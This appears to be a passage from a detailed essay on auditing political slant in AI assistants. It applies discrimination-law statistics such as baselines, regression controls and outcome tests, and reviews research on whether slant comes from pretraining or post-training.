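One reply auditors have is to keep the request identical and change only the user, who mentions volunteering for the Republicans in one version and for the Democrats in the other. This is the closest equivalent to changing the name on a résumé. However, it tests how the model treats people, and an assistant that refuses to argue for immigration limits might refuse both volunteers, in which case the test would show no difference. This test also does not fully satisfy the critics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out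 that researchers commonly equate the effect of *perceived* race with disparate treatment, and question whether they are the same.

Another reply is to keep the politician's conduct the same and change the party. An auditor can ask for a speech attacking a senator who took bribes, or defending a president who governed by executive order, and vary only whether the politician is a Democrat or a Republican. The content then stays almost constant. This works well for scandals and procedures but not for policies, where the disagreement is about the content.

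For policy requests, the auditor can have people from both parties rate each pair before the test and discard any pair that either group considers unfairly matched. A gap that persists in the remaining pairs is much harder to attribute to careless wording. The auditor can also run the toxicity filter on the requests alone and compare only pairs with similar scores, but this risks hiding the problem if the filter learned from skewed labels.

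These precautions address the practical half of the objection, but not the question of whether two positions deserve the same treatment. Raters from both parties might agree that a request for an essay on the dangers of vaccines is the exact counterpart of one on their benefits, and a developer could still have a good reason to handle the two differently. Before calling such a difference slant, the auditor has to choose a baseline, and equal treatment is only one option.

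## What should count as neutral?

Choosing a baseline is an old problem in employment law. A low number of Black teachers at a school means little until one knows how many a fair employer would have hired, which depends on who could have filled the jobs. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), 3.7% of new teachers were Black, and whether to count teachers in the city of St. Louis was only part of the dispute.

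| Comparison group | Black share | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the district | About 2% | No shortfall |
| Teachers in St. Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | A small shortfall, possibly due to chance |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | A large shortfall |
| People who applied for the jobs | Unknown | No shortfall, according to the district |

The Supreme Court rejected the trial court's comparison of teachers with pupils because pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. The general population can be a fair comparison for truck drivers, since many people can learn to drive a truck, but teaching requires qualifications.

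The other three comparisons were defensible. The school district wanted to exclude the city of St. Louis, arguing that the city's effort to keep its own teaching staff 50% Black distorted the figures. Justice Stevens replied that a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city. The district also argued, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States Brief for Petitioners*, that it hired Black applicants at a higher rate than applicants generally. Justice White (1977), in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, expressed reservations about how little attention the Court had paid to applicants. But applicant figures can mislead too, because people who expect an employer to reject them may not apply.

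Each comparison group implies a different view of what would have happened without discrimination. Similarly, each baseline for a language model implies a different view of how the model would respond without slant.

### Five baselines

People who argue about the politics of language models use at least five baselines, often without saying which.

- *Equal treatment of mirrored requests.* An assistant is neutral if it gives a conservative request and its liberal counterpart the same help. Paired-prompt audits use this baseline. It works badly if one of the two requests asks the assistant to defend something false or dangerous.
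- *The median of public opinion.* If one lined up the whole population from left to right on an issue, a neutral assistant would stand with the person in the middle. The result depends on the country and the year, and the person in the middle may be wrong about the facts.
- *Users' perceptions.* An assistant is neutral if people from both parties see no lean in its answers. The dashboard on which Americans of both parties rated models' answers works this way. This baseline respects the judgement of the people who use the product, but if the two parties disagree about an answer, no change will satisfy both.
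- *Expert consensus.* A neutral assistant repeats what most specialists believe. This is practical for technical questions. Specialists may have a political lean of their own, however, and they have no special authority over values.
- *Factual accuracy.* A neutral assistant says what is true, whichever side it helps. Accuracy cannot settle questions of value, and an assistant can also mislead with true statements by leaving out those that favour one side.

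Researchers can also build a baseline by retraining a model without the disputed choice. Comparing the two models measures what the choice changed, but not whether the result is fair.

### The same answer on different baselines

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, and the assistant says yes and adds that the evidence is very strong. Another user asks whether American states should keep the death penalty. The assistant gives the main arguments on each side and declines to choose.

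| Baseline | Climate answer | Death penalty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Leans left: it accepts one side's claim and rejects the other's | Neutral |
| Median of US opinion | Close to neutral, but more certain than the typical American | Leans slightly left, since a small majority supports the death penalty for murder |
| Users' perceptions | Probably leans left in the eyes of many Republicans | Probably neutral |
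| Expert consensus | Neutral | No verdict on the moral question |
| Factual accuracy | Neutral | No verdict, unless it misstates the evidence |

If the assistant handled the climate question like the death penalty question, with a balanced overview and no conclusion, the verdicts would change. Its answer would count as neutral under equal treatment but as right-leaning under expert consensus and accuracy.

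The death penalty question also has a factual part, whether executions deter murder. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, cites a 2012 review that found the research "not informative" about any deterrent effect. An assistant would therefore be to the right of the expert baseline if it listed deterrence as a proven benefit, and to the left if it said research had disproved it.

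### Separating facts from values

One proposal uses different baselines for different kinds of question. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, recommends that assistants be accurate about facts and neutral on "lawful normative views", meaning lawful opinions about what ought to happen. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* turns this idea into a plan to score a model's viewpoint preferences separately from its epistemic integrity, or commitment to finding the truth.

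The separation is useful because a model can fail on either measure alone. It might prefer liberal policies but report inconvenient evidence accurately, or show no preference but misstate evidence to agree with whoever is asking. The Manifund framework suggests testing prompts that encourage value-neutral forecasting, based on methods in Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Forecasts suit this purpose because they can eventually be checked against events. If a model's predictions about taxes, crime and immigration erred more often in the direction that one party's theories imply, the model would be inaccurate as well as unbalanced.

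For questions without such a check, an auditor cannot change the facts to see whether the answers change with them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, show in a mathematical model that an auditor can still work out how strongly an AI adviser responds to the facts. The auditor varies what users say they want independently of what they say they believe. For example, one test user might favour a carbon tax and expect it to cut emissions, while another favours it but doubts that it would work. The method's practical value depends on whether real assistants behave like the adviser in the model.

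The main difficulty is that somebody has to decide which questions are factual. "Does immigration lower wages?" sounds factual, but the answer depends on whose wages are measured and over what period, and those choices involve judgements about who matters. A developer that wanted a slant could describe its own side's values as facts and the other side's facts as opinions.

Even a careful measurement of viewpoint contains a baseline. Rozado used four methods:

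1. comparing models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress;
2. classifying the policies they recommended;
3. scoring how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures;
4. giving them political quizzes.

Assistants leaned left on all four measures. Base models leaned mildly left on three but scored near the centre on the quizzes. Rozado suggests this may be because base models often answer quizzes incoherently, which would hide a lean.

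The wording method treats the midpoint between the two parties' vocabularies as neutral. Rozado notes that this may not be fair, since phrases Democrats favour, such as "gun violence" and "health insurance", may be more common in everyday speech than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". A model that wrote like an ordinary person could then appear to lean left.

### Whether training for accuracy produces a lean

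The choice between accuracy and equal treatment would matter less if the two agreed in practice. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements. Three were existing tests of general, encyclopedic and scientific knowledge, and they had language models generate the fourth from obvious facts and falsehoods.

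They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually showed a larger gap. The gap was large on labour unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the right-leaning statements scored higher.

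Political content in the training material does not readily explain the result. The researchers found it in only about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared some superficial style, such as more negative words. A very simple model based only on short word sequences reproduced the lean for the generated facts, so style may explain that case, but the model did not reproduce the lean for the other three collections.

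Fulay and colleagues do not determine what caused the preference. The left-leaning statements may have contained more true claims, but this can explain only part of the preference, because many political statements are about values and are neither true nor false. The models may also have learned in pretraining to associate the style and subjects of reliable text with the left, which would make the slant inherited. Finally, GPT-3.5 wrote the test statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

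Correcting the lean would make the model less truthful if the left-leaning statements really were more accurate, but not if the models had only learned an association. In either case, the lean would be emergent if the developer trained only for truth. The experiment examined small reward models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and not finished assistants, so it shows that the two baselines can conflict but not how often they do in current products.

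### How courts adjust for relevant differences

Instead of choosing between equal treatment and accuracy, an auditor can ask whether an assistant treats the two sides equally *when their requests are equally accurate*. Courts make this kind of adjustment with multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor is related to an outcome while holding other factors constant. For the refusals in the running example, a simple version is

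R = a + b·C + c·T + d·F + error.

R is 1 if the assistant refuses a request and 0 if it does not. C is 1 for a conservative request and 0 for a liberal one. T is the request's toxicity score, and F is the number of false claims the user asks the assistant to defend. The regression finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the data. The important one is b, the gap in refusal rates between conservative and liberal requests with the same toxicity and accuracy. Without T and F in the equation, b is the original gap of eight percentage points.

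The leading case on this method is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). An agricultural service in North Carolina had run separate branches for Black and white staff until 1965 and paid the Black staff less. The plaintiffs used regressions to compare employees with the same job title, education and length of service, and found that Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. An appeals court dismissed these results because the regressions left out some measurable influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

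The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It said that a regression that accounts for the major factors is normally acceptable evidence, and that a missing factor only affects how much weight the regression deserves. The employer's own expert had also found a gap of $384 in 1975. The gap rose to $475 when the expert added a ranking of job performance, although a fifth of the data was then missing.

The National Academies describe a 1988 appeals court decision, *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, in which the employer objected that a regression left out some factors. The court required the employer to show that each missing factor was relevant and would have weakened the evidence of a pay gap. Under the same rule, a critic of a language model could rely on a regression that doesn't measure everything that might affect a refusal. A developer who objected to a missing factor would have to show that it was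 relevant and would have weakened the evidence of slant. Developers are well placed to do this because they hold the filter scores and other records.

### When a missing control creates a false gap

A missing factor matters most if it affects the outcome and also differs between the groups. The regression then attributes its effect to group membership, which is called omitted-variable bias. *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Akerlof, Baum and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the Supreme Court's own decisions. In its 2020 term, the Court agreed to hear 3.9% of cases from people who paid its fee and 0.1% from those too poor to pay. This gap may reflect the types of cases each group brings rather than discrimination against the poor. Many of the poorer petitioners may be prisoners disputing the facts of their convictions, and the Court rarely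 takes such cases from anyone.

The running example could have the same explanation. Suppose an auditor sends the assistant 1,000 requests from each side and sorts the requests into harsh and mild.

| | Conservative requests refused | Liberal requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 110 of 500 (22%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Mild | 10 of 500 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

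The assistant treats conservative and liberal requests the same when they are equally harsh. The overall gap exists only because the auditor wrote more harsh conservative requests than harsh liberal ones. The gap of eight percentage points equals the effect of harshness (20 points) multiplied by the difference in how common harsh requests are (50% of conservative requests minus 10% of liberal ones). When the regression includes harshness, b falls to zero.

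### When a control hides a real gap

The same table can also conceal a slant. Suppose the requests were sorted by the assistant's toxicity filter, which was trained on skewed labels. Readers from both parties would have called only 100 requests on each side harsh, so the filter has mislabelled 400 ordinary conservative requests. In the regression, b is still zero, because the control now includes the filter's errors. If the auditor used the readers' judgements instead, harsh requests would be equally common on both sides and the whole eight-point gap would remain.

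This error is included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes the law professor Ian Ayres on how it would affect *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. Controlling for education in a regression would have made much of the racial gap disappear, even though the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma requirement itself. The error can also hide intent. American lenders and federal insurers once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would show no discrimination, because lenders and insurers used neighbourhood to discriminate.

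American courts call such controls "tainted" and examine them individually. According to the National Academies, one court accepted academic rank as a control in a university pay case after the university showed that it did not discriminate in assigning ranks. In a case against Microsoft, another court approved leaving out two factors that might themselves have reflected bias against women. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to use toxicity scores to explain refusals should first show that the scores are politically fair, for example by comparing them with ratings from people of both parties.

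Sometimes nobody can establish whether a control is tainted. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the two sides disagreed about whether the university's "personal rating" of applicants, which covered qualities such as character, reflected bias against Asian Americans. Akerlof and colleagues, who supported Harvard, report that being Asian American lowered the estimated chance of admission by 0.08 percentage points with the rating in the regression and by 0.34 points without it. The trial judge considered both versions reasonable and looked at each. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 over its use of race in admissions but did not resolve the statistical dispute.

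Reporting results with and without a disputed control is good practice for auditors of language models too. Akerlof and colleagues add that researchers should be able to justify their choice of controls before seeing the results. Otherwise a critic could drop controls until a gap appears, or a developer could add them until it disappears.

### Comparing requests of equal risk

The right controls also depend on the legal question. A regression with every available control mainly tests for disparate treatment. The example with the mislabelled requests involved no disparate treatment, because the assistant applied the same threshold to every request and the harm came from the scores. Testing for disparate impact requires checking whether the scores were justified.

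Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for what the decision is supposed to be based on. They demonstrate the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe that person has a weapon, so the relevant factor is the probability of finding one.

1. Use all the available information to estimate the probability that each person was carrying a weapon.
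2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated probability.
3. Test how far the result could change if officers had noticed something that the records do not contain.

Without any controls, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians did. Controlling for everything officers knew before the frisk reduced this to about 1.2, while controlling only for the probability of a weapon increased it to about 2. The full set of controls had hidden part of the disparity because it included signs such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but poor predictors of a weapon. When controlling only for the probability of a weapon, the disparity would persist even if an unrecorded factor tripled the odds both of a frisk and of finding a weapon.

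For an assistant, the corresponding factor is the probability that fulfilling a request would cause harm. A gap in how it treats requests of equal risk would be evidence of an unjustified effect, though not of intent. Jung and colleagues also simulated police who ignored race entirely, and their method still found large disparities. The simulated officers relied on signs that had little to do with weapons. A badly trained filter could similarly produce a political disparity that its developer didn't intend.

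The direction of a gap may also depend on the level of risk. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked Black pedestrians more often. Similarly, an assistant might refuse mild conservative requests more often than mild liberal ones, but harsh liberal requests more often than harsh conservative ones. A single average could then show a lean either way, depending on how many mild and harsh requests the auditor included.

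### Testing refusals by their results

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler method, the outcome test, which is based on how decisions turned out. Becker argued that if a bank applies the same standard to everyone, the Black and white applicants it accepts should repay their loans at the same rate. If the Black borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard.

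For an assistant, the decision to test is the refusal, which succeeds if it prevents harm. The refused essay does not exist, but a developer can often produce it in a closed test by switching off the filter. Readers from both parties could then judge whether it is harmful, for example because it defames a real person or encourages violence. Suppose they find that 30 of the 120 refused conservative essays (25%) and 20 of the 40 refused liberal ones (50%) are harmful. The assistant would then seem to refuse conservative requests on weaker grounds.

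This conclusion could still be wrong, because the outcome test compares averages, which can differ between groups even when both face the same cutoff. Jung and colleagues give an example in which white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance treats both groups alike, yet its Black borrowers repay more often, so the test wrongly suggests discrimination against Black applicants. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

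The same thing can happen with refusals. An assistant might refuse any request with at least a 50% chance of causing harm. If the risky conservative requests all have a 60% chance and the risky liberal ones a 90% chance, about 60% of the refused conservative requests would have caused harm, compared with 90% of the refused liberal ones. The test would indicate a double standard even though the assistant applied the same threshold to both groups. With other mixtures of risk, the test could fail to detect a real double standard.

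An auditor with the developer's cooperation can largely avoid this problem by estimating the risk of every request and comparing refusals among requests of equal risk. This is easier than in policing, where nobody learns whether the people officers did not frisk were carrying weapons. The auditor can read the answers the assistant gave, and the developer can generate answers to the requests the assistant refused.

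The harder problem is defining harm. A weapon is either present or not, but people disagree, partly along political lines, about whether an essay against immigration harms immigrants. If left-leaning readers judged the essays, their ratings could make a slanted filter look accurate. The test is therefore most convincing for concrete harms, such as defamation, threats and help with crimes. For politically disputed harms, researchers still have to decide which baseline to use.

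### What the choice of baseline decides

The choice of baseline determines whether there is any slant to explain. If the baseline is equal treatment, the assistant's answer about global warming leans left, and an investigator can ask whether the developer intended that. If the baseline is accuracy, the answer doesn't lean, and the developer has nothing to justify. In the running example, the gap is eight percentage points or zero, depending on whether the investigator accepts the filter's toxicity scores.

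The baseline also affects how to interpret what the developer knew. If a developer trains for accuracy and expects the model to look left-leaning in a paired-prompt audit, it acts in spite of that result, not because of it, and under *Feeney* that is not enough to prove purpose. But if a developer chooses a baseline for its political effect, the resulting slant is intended, even if every later step follows the baseline.

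Checking for consistency is one way to tell intended slant from emergent slant. Suppose an assistant corrects users who deny that humans are warming the planet, but offers a balanced overview to users who say that rent control makes housing more plentiful, a claim most economists reject. The developer cannot defend both answers by appealing to expert consensus. The inconsistency may be an accident of training, but if the developer's written guidelines require it, they are evidence that the developer intended the slant.

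Executive Order 14319's truth-seeking principle relies on accuracy, while its neutrality principle seems closer to equal treatment. The order does not explain what a vendor should do when the two principles conflict. Before enforcing the order's ban on intentional slant, an agency would have to tell vendors which baseline it will use for which questions.

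## At which stage of training does slant arise?

An audit of a finished assistant can show that it refuses more conservative requests than liberal ones, but not when in training that gap arose. Researchers who have earlier versions of the model can run the same test on them. If the base model already shows the gap, the training text is the likely source. If only the finished assistant shows it, post-training either created the gap or brought out a tendency already latent in the base model.

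### How to compare versions of a model

A base model and the assistant built from it share pretraining text, size and design, so only post-training can explain a difference between them. Comparisons between two companies' assistants are harder to interpret because the assistants may differ in all these respects.

Many developers of open models publish both versions, and a few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released a checkpoint from the end of each main step of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (on example conversations), preference training (on pairs of answers) and reinforcement learning (on tasks that earn a reward).

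If a refusal gap were one percentage point in the base model, one after fine-tuning and six after preference training, an investigator would start with the preference pairs and whoever ranked them.

A test designed for assistants may miss a base model's political slant, because base models do not reliably answer questions. Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training can show when its behaviour changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the training, train again and compare the results.

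### Retraining models on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how training text affects political slant. Later research on the origins of slant largely starts from their work. They gathered six collections of text, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections from both news sites and Reddit, and removed anything that a classifier judged potentially hateful. They then continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection. They measured the effect with the Political Compass test, a quiz of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10.

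Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. News articles moved RoBERTa's social score by only 0.64 on average, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. Text can therefore cause a lean, but a modest amount of new text usually shifts a model only slightly if it has already learned from far more.

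Feng and colleagues also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The detectors built on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against Black, Muslim and LGBTQ people, while those built on right-leaning text were better at recognising it against white people. The differences were mostly one or two points. The developer of the toxicity filter in the running example could therefore use perfectly balanced labels and still end up with a slightly slanted filter because of the text used to train the underlying model.

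### Evidence that the lean comes from pretraining

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they examined. They also tested the models trained on those sets, using 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version. From the answers they calculated the models' stances on eight policy areas, on a scale from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

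The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as the later checkpoints. For example, it favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed stricter migration policy. Its stances were generally weaker, and on two of the eight areas they were not statistically distinguishable from zero. They correlated closely with the stances in the documents it had learned from, at about 0.91 or 0.92 (the maximum is 1). After supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between the model's stances and those in its fine-tuning data was only a little higher, at 0.96.

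This is good evidence that a lean existed before post-training, but weaker evidence that these particular documents caused it. The correlations are based on only eight policy areas. The stances in different developers' pretraining collections also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a collection it had never been trained on. Post-training may also have strengthened the lean, since the positions in the fine-tuning examples were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining text on five of the eight areas.

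Lerner and Yvon avoided the problem of questioning base models by not asking them anything. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ P) / L)

P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and L is the number of word fragments in it. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones.

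They applied this to party manifestos and parliamentary speeches, using five base models and the finished version of each. The table gives the results on European Parliament speeches for one pair, the base and finished versions of Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model.

| Speakers | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-left group | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Centre-right group | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| Greens and regional parties | 30.1 | 36.0 |
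| Members of no group, treated as far right | 30.8 | 36.9 |

Post-training raised every figure but barely changed the order of the party groups. In each model family, the correlation between the base and finished versions across all party groups was at least 0.97. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences between parties come from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects them.

However, perplexity measures familiarity more than favour. The models predicted centre-right speeches as well as centre-left ones, and Green speeches nearly as badly as far-right ones, so they seem to predict mainstream politicians best. A model could predict a nationalist speech very well and still refuse to write one. But familiarity has practical effects, because the models also translated the less predictable groups' speeches less accurately.

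### Evidence that the lean comes from post-training

Bladon and Bent reached the opposite conclusion about national preferences. They compared the base and finished versions of seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model read short accounts of disputes between two countries and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country blames a navigation error.

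To rule out accidental preferences, they swapped the order of the countries, swapped the roles of aggressor and defender, and asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A real preference should reverse the answer when the question says "less", so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually reversed. They scored each model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that it would choose a given country, where zero means no preference.

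The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 for China, which was not significantly different from zero. The finished version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models moved against China during post-training, while three of the four Chinese models moved towards it and the fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly against it. Six of the seven therefore moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's region.

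Six out of seven is fairly weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight if each model were equally likely to move either way. A test that takes the size of the shifts into account gives a probability of about 3%, but Qwen alone contributes more than a third of the total shift. The finished models also did not consistently favour their own countries. Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China, and Mistral, a French model, was biased against France when the questions were in English and mildly in its favour when they were in French.

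Comparing checkpoints can help locate the post-training step at which a slant arises. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks how strongly versions of Olmo 3.1 prefer harmless options. In the chat assistant, this preference stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at preference training. A reasoning model from the closely related Olmo 3 series went through the same sequence of steps but stayed near the base level throughout. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, whereas the chat assistant's pairs ranked replies to users. The content of the preference data therefore seems to matter more than the training method. Neither result concerns party politics directly, but a preference for harmlessness could affect which political requests an assistant refuses.

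### Neutral answers from a partisan base model

Post-training can also make a model's answers more balanced. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and finished versions of the same small Llama 3.1 model that Lerner and Yvon tested, having each continue 84 openings, most of them political. The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster, but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The finished model gave balanced answers to all the political openings, including a neutral description of Medicare for All and a list of arguments for and against abortion access.

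Tam also examined the model's internal activity. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the finished model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Along this direction, the 84 openings covered a range of 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the finished one. Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features, and identified five features linked to partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden. These features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the finished one.

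To test cause and effect, Tam strengthened individual features while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", whereas the finished model still gave a neutral description. In the earlier work, however, strengthening the whole partisan direction had made the finished model reverse its stance on some topics. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it.

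The evidence is stronger for the finished model than for the base model. Tam accepts that the base model's scores along the partisan direction cannot be read as Republican or Democratic, because that direction came from the finished model. Partisan structure inside a model also does not mean that the model favours one party, since it has to distinguish the two parties' rhetoric to write a convincing speech for either. The finding matters mainly because it suggests that neutral answers could be fragile, for example if a conversation reveals the user's politics.

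### Does subject matter or measurement explain the disagreement?

Lerner and Yvon studied the same two versions of the same model as Tam, and both studies looked at party politics. Lerner and Yvon found that post-training changed almost nothing, while Tam found that it turned partisan answers into balanced ones. The difference must come largely from how they measured slant, because perplexity shows how well a model predicts a given text, while Tam's openings show what the model writes.

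Another problem with surveys and forced choices is that base models answer them so inconsistently. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, put questions from a European values survey to more than 30 models. They asked each question in 5,760 ways by changing the order of the answers, the language, the labels (letters or numbers) and the final character of the prompt. They counted a model as consistent if its most common answer made up at least 40% of its responses, twice what guessing among five options would give. Only seven models passed, and none was a base model. Even the most consistent model gave its most common answer only 59% of the time.

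Such instability can look like neutrality. A base model that always picks the first option will favour China in one order and the other country in the reverse order, so its average score is zero, the same as that of a model with no preference. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may have had preferences that the test did not bring out. The test did detect a strong preference in Qwen's finished version, but it might still miss a weak one in a base model.

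Forced choices can also exaggerate the slant users will see. When Bladon and Bent asked the finished Qwen model to give its reasons before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country. The choice of test also affects results for the largest commercial models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine of them and found that they looked centrist on real Swiss referendums but progressive on the more abstract questions of a voting advice website.

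A non-political study suggests how both origins could be real. Vo and colleagues asked Olmo 3 models to make thousands of arbitrary choices and checked whether each favourite answer survived when they put the question in 30 everyday situations. For instance, a model that favoured the monarch butterfly had to suggest a butterfly for a birthday invitation. In the base model, 9.8% of the questions produced a favourite that survived and 8.0% produced one that did not. By the end of post-training, these figures had risen to 12.6% and 38.9%, so post-training mostly added habits that depended on the wording.

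If political leans behave the same way, a study that uses one wording will tend to attribute slant to post-training, and a study that averages over many wordings will find more slant that dates from pretraining. This fits the results of Ceron and colleagues, who used 72 versions of every statement. An investigator could also reword an audit's questions to estimate roughly when a slant arose. The estimate would be rough because, even among the most stable favourites in the fine-tuned Olmo 3 model, about 38% differed from the base model's top answer.

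Subject matter may still explain part of the disagreement. Training text from many countries could contain opposing views of an international dispute that roughly cancel out, while its views on welfare or the environment lean one way. None of these studies used the same kind of test on the same models for both kinds of subject, so their results cannot fully separate the two explanations.

### Dividing a gap between two stages

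When pretraining text and post-training both contribute to a slant, one can try to estimate each one's share. In the audit of 400 pairs, the assistant refused 12% of conservative requests and 6% of liberal ones. Suppose the refusals come from the model itself, which learned from raters' labels what to refuse, and the developer trains three more versions, one with politically balanced labels, one with politically balanced pretraining text, and one with both.

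| | Original labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 6 points | 2 points |
| Balanced text | 3 points | 0 points |

If the developer balances the labels first, the gap falls from 6 points to 2, so post-training seems to account for 4 points and the text for the other 2. If the developer balances the text first, the gap falls from 6 to 3, and post-training seems to account for only 3. Neither order is more correct. A common solution is to average over both orders, which gives 3.5 points to post-training and 2.5 to the text. In game theory, this average is known as the Shapley value.

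The order matters because the two causes interact. Skewed text alone produces a gap of 2 points and skewed labels alone produce a gap of 3, but together they produce a gap of 6. The extra point arises only when both are present, and averaging over the two orders divides it equally between them.

A refusal threshold could produce such an interaction. Suppose the model refuses any request whose hostility it rates at 0.7 or above, and an ordinary request for an essay on immigration limits deserves 0.5. If skewed text and skewed labels each add 0.15, either one alone raises the rating to 0.65 and the model still writes the essay, but both together raise it to 0.80 and the model refuses.

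If the correct score for the request were instead 0.6, either skew alone would be enough to cause a refusal, so the model would still refuse after only one was corrected. A developer who balances the labels and sees no improvement therefore cannot conclude that the labels were harmless.

These figures can also mislead anyone who asks how large the gap would have been but for one cause. The gap would have been 4 points smaller without the skewed labels, and 3 points smaller without the skewed text. These reductions add up to 7 points, more than the whole gap, because both include the point that depends on both causes. An expert who reported only one of them could make either stage look like the main cause.

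In a real measurement with 400 pairs, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of about 2 points, so an interaction of 1 point would be too small to detect. Pretraining a commercial model again just to test different text would also be extremely expensive.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment with the same design that took less compute. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and example answers, running each combination three times with different random settings. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a standard measure of how well models fit into groups,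 which has a maximum of 1, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

Both scores are low, so much of the variation followed neither grouping. The two base models differed in design as well as training text. More importantly for political slant, Itzhak and colleagues varied only the instruction data and did not examine preference training, the stage at which the Olmo assistant came to prefer harmless options.

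### Why the stage does not settle intent

Developers can introduce slant deliberately in pretraining as well as in post-training. The partisan versions of RoBERTa got their slant entirely from additional pretraining text, which Feng and colleagues had picked for its politics. A commercial developer could do the same, and a comparison of base and finished models would then correctly place the slant in pretraining, even though it was deliberate.

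Post-training can also tilt a model politically without anyone intending it. Fulay and colleagues tested publicly available reward models trained on people's general preferences between answers, and all of them gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements. A developer who used one to make an assistant more helpful could unknowingly push the assistant to the left. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their data whether a national preference is deliberate or a side effect of training for helpfulness or harmlessness.

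Knowing the stage at which a slant arose shows investigators whose decisions to examine. If a gap first appears at preference training, they should ask for the instructions to raters and the results of any alternatives the developer tried. If it is already present in the base model, they need records of how the developer filtered and weighted the training text. A company that built its assistant on another developer's base model did not cause a slant that dates from pretraining, although it may have chosen that model for its politics.

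### Must aligned models lean left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that the ordinary aims of post-training inevitably produce a left-leaning model. "Aligned" here means trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, a common summary of what developers aim for. If this is right, a left lean would be very weak evidence of what a particular developer wanted.

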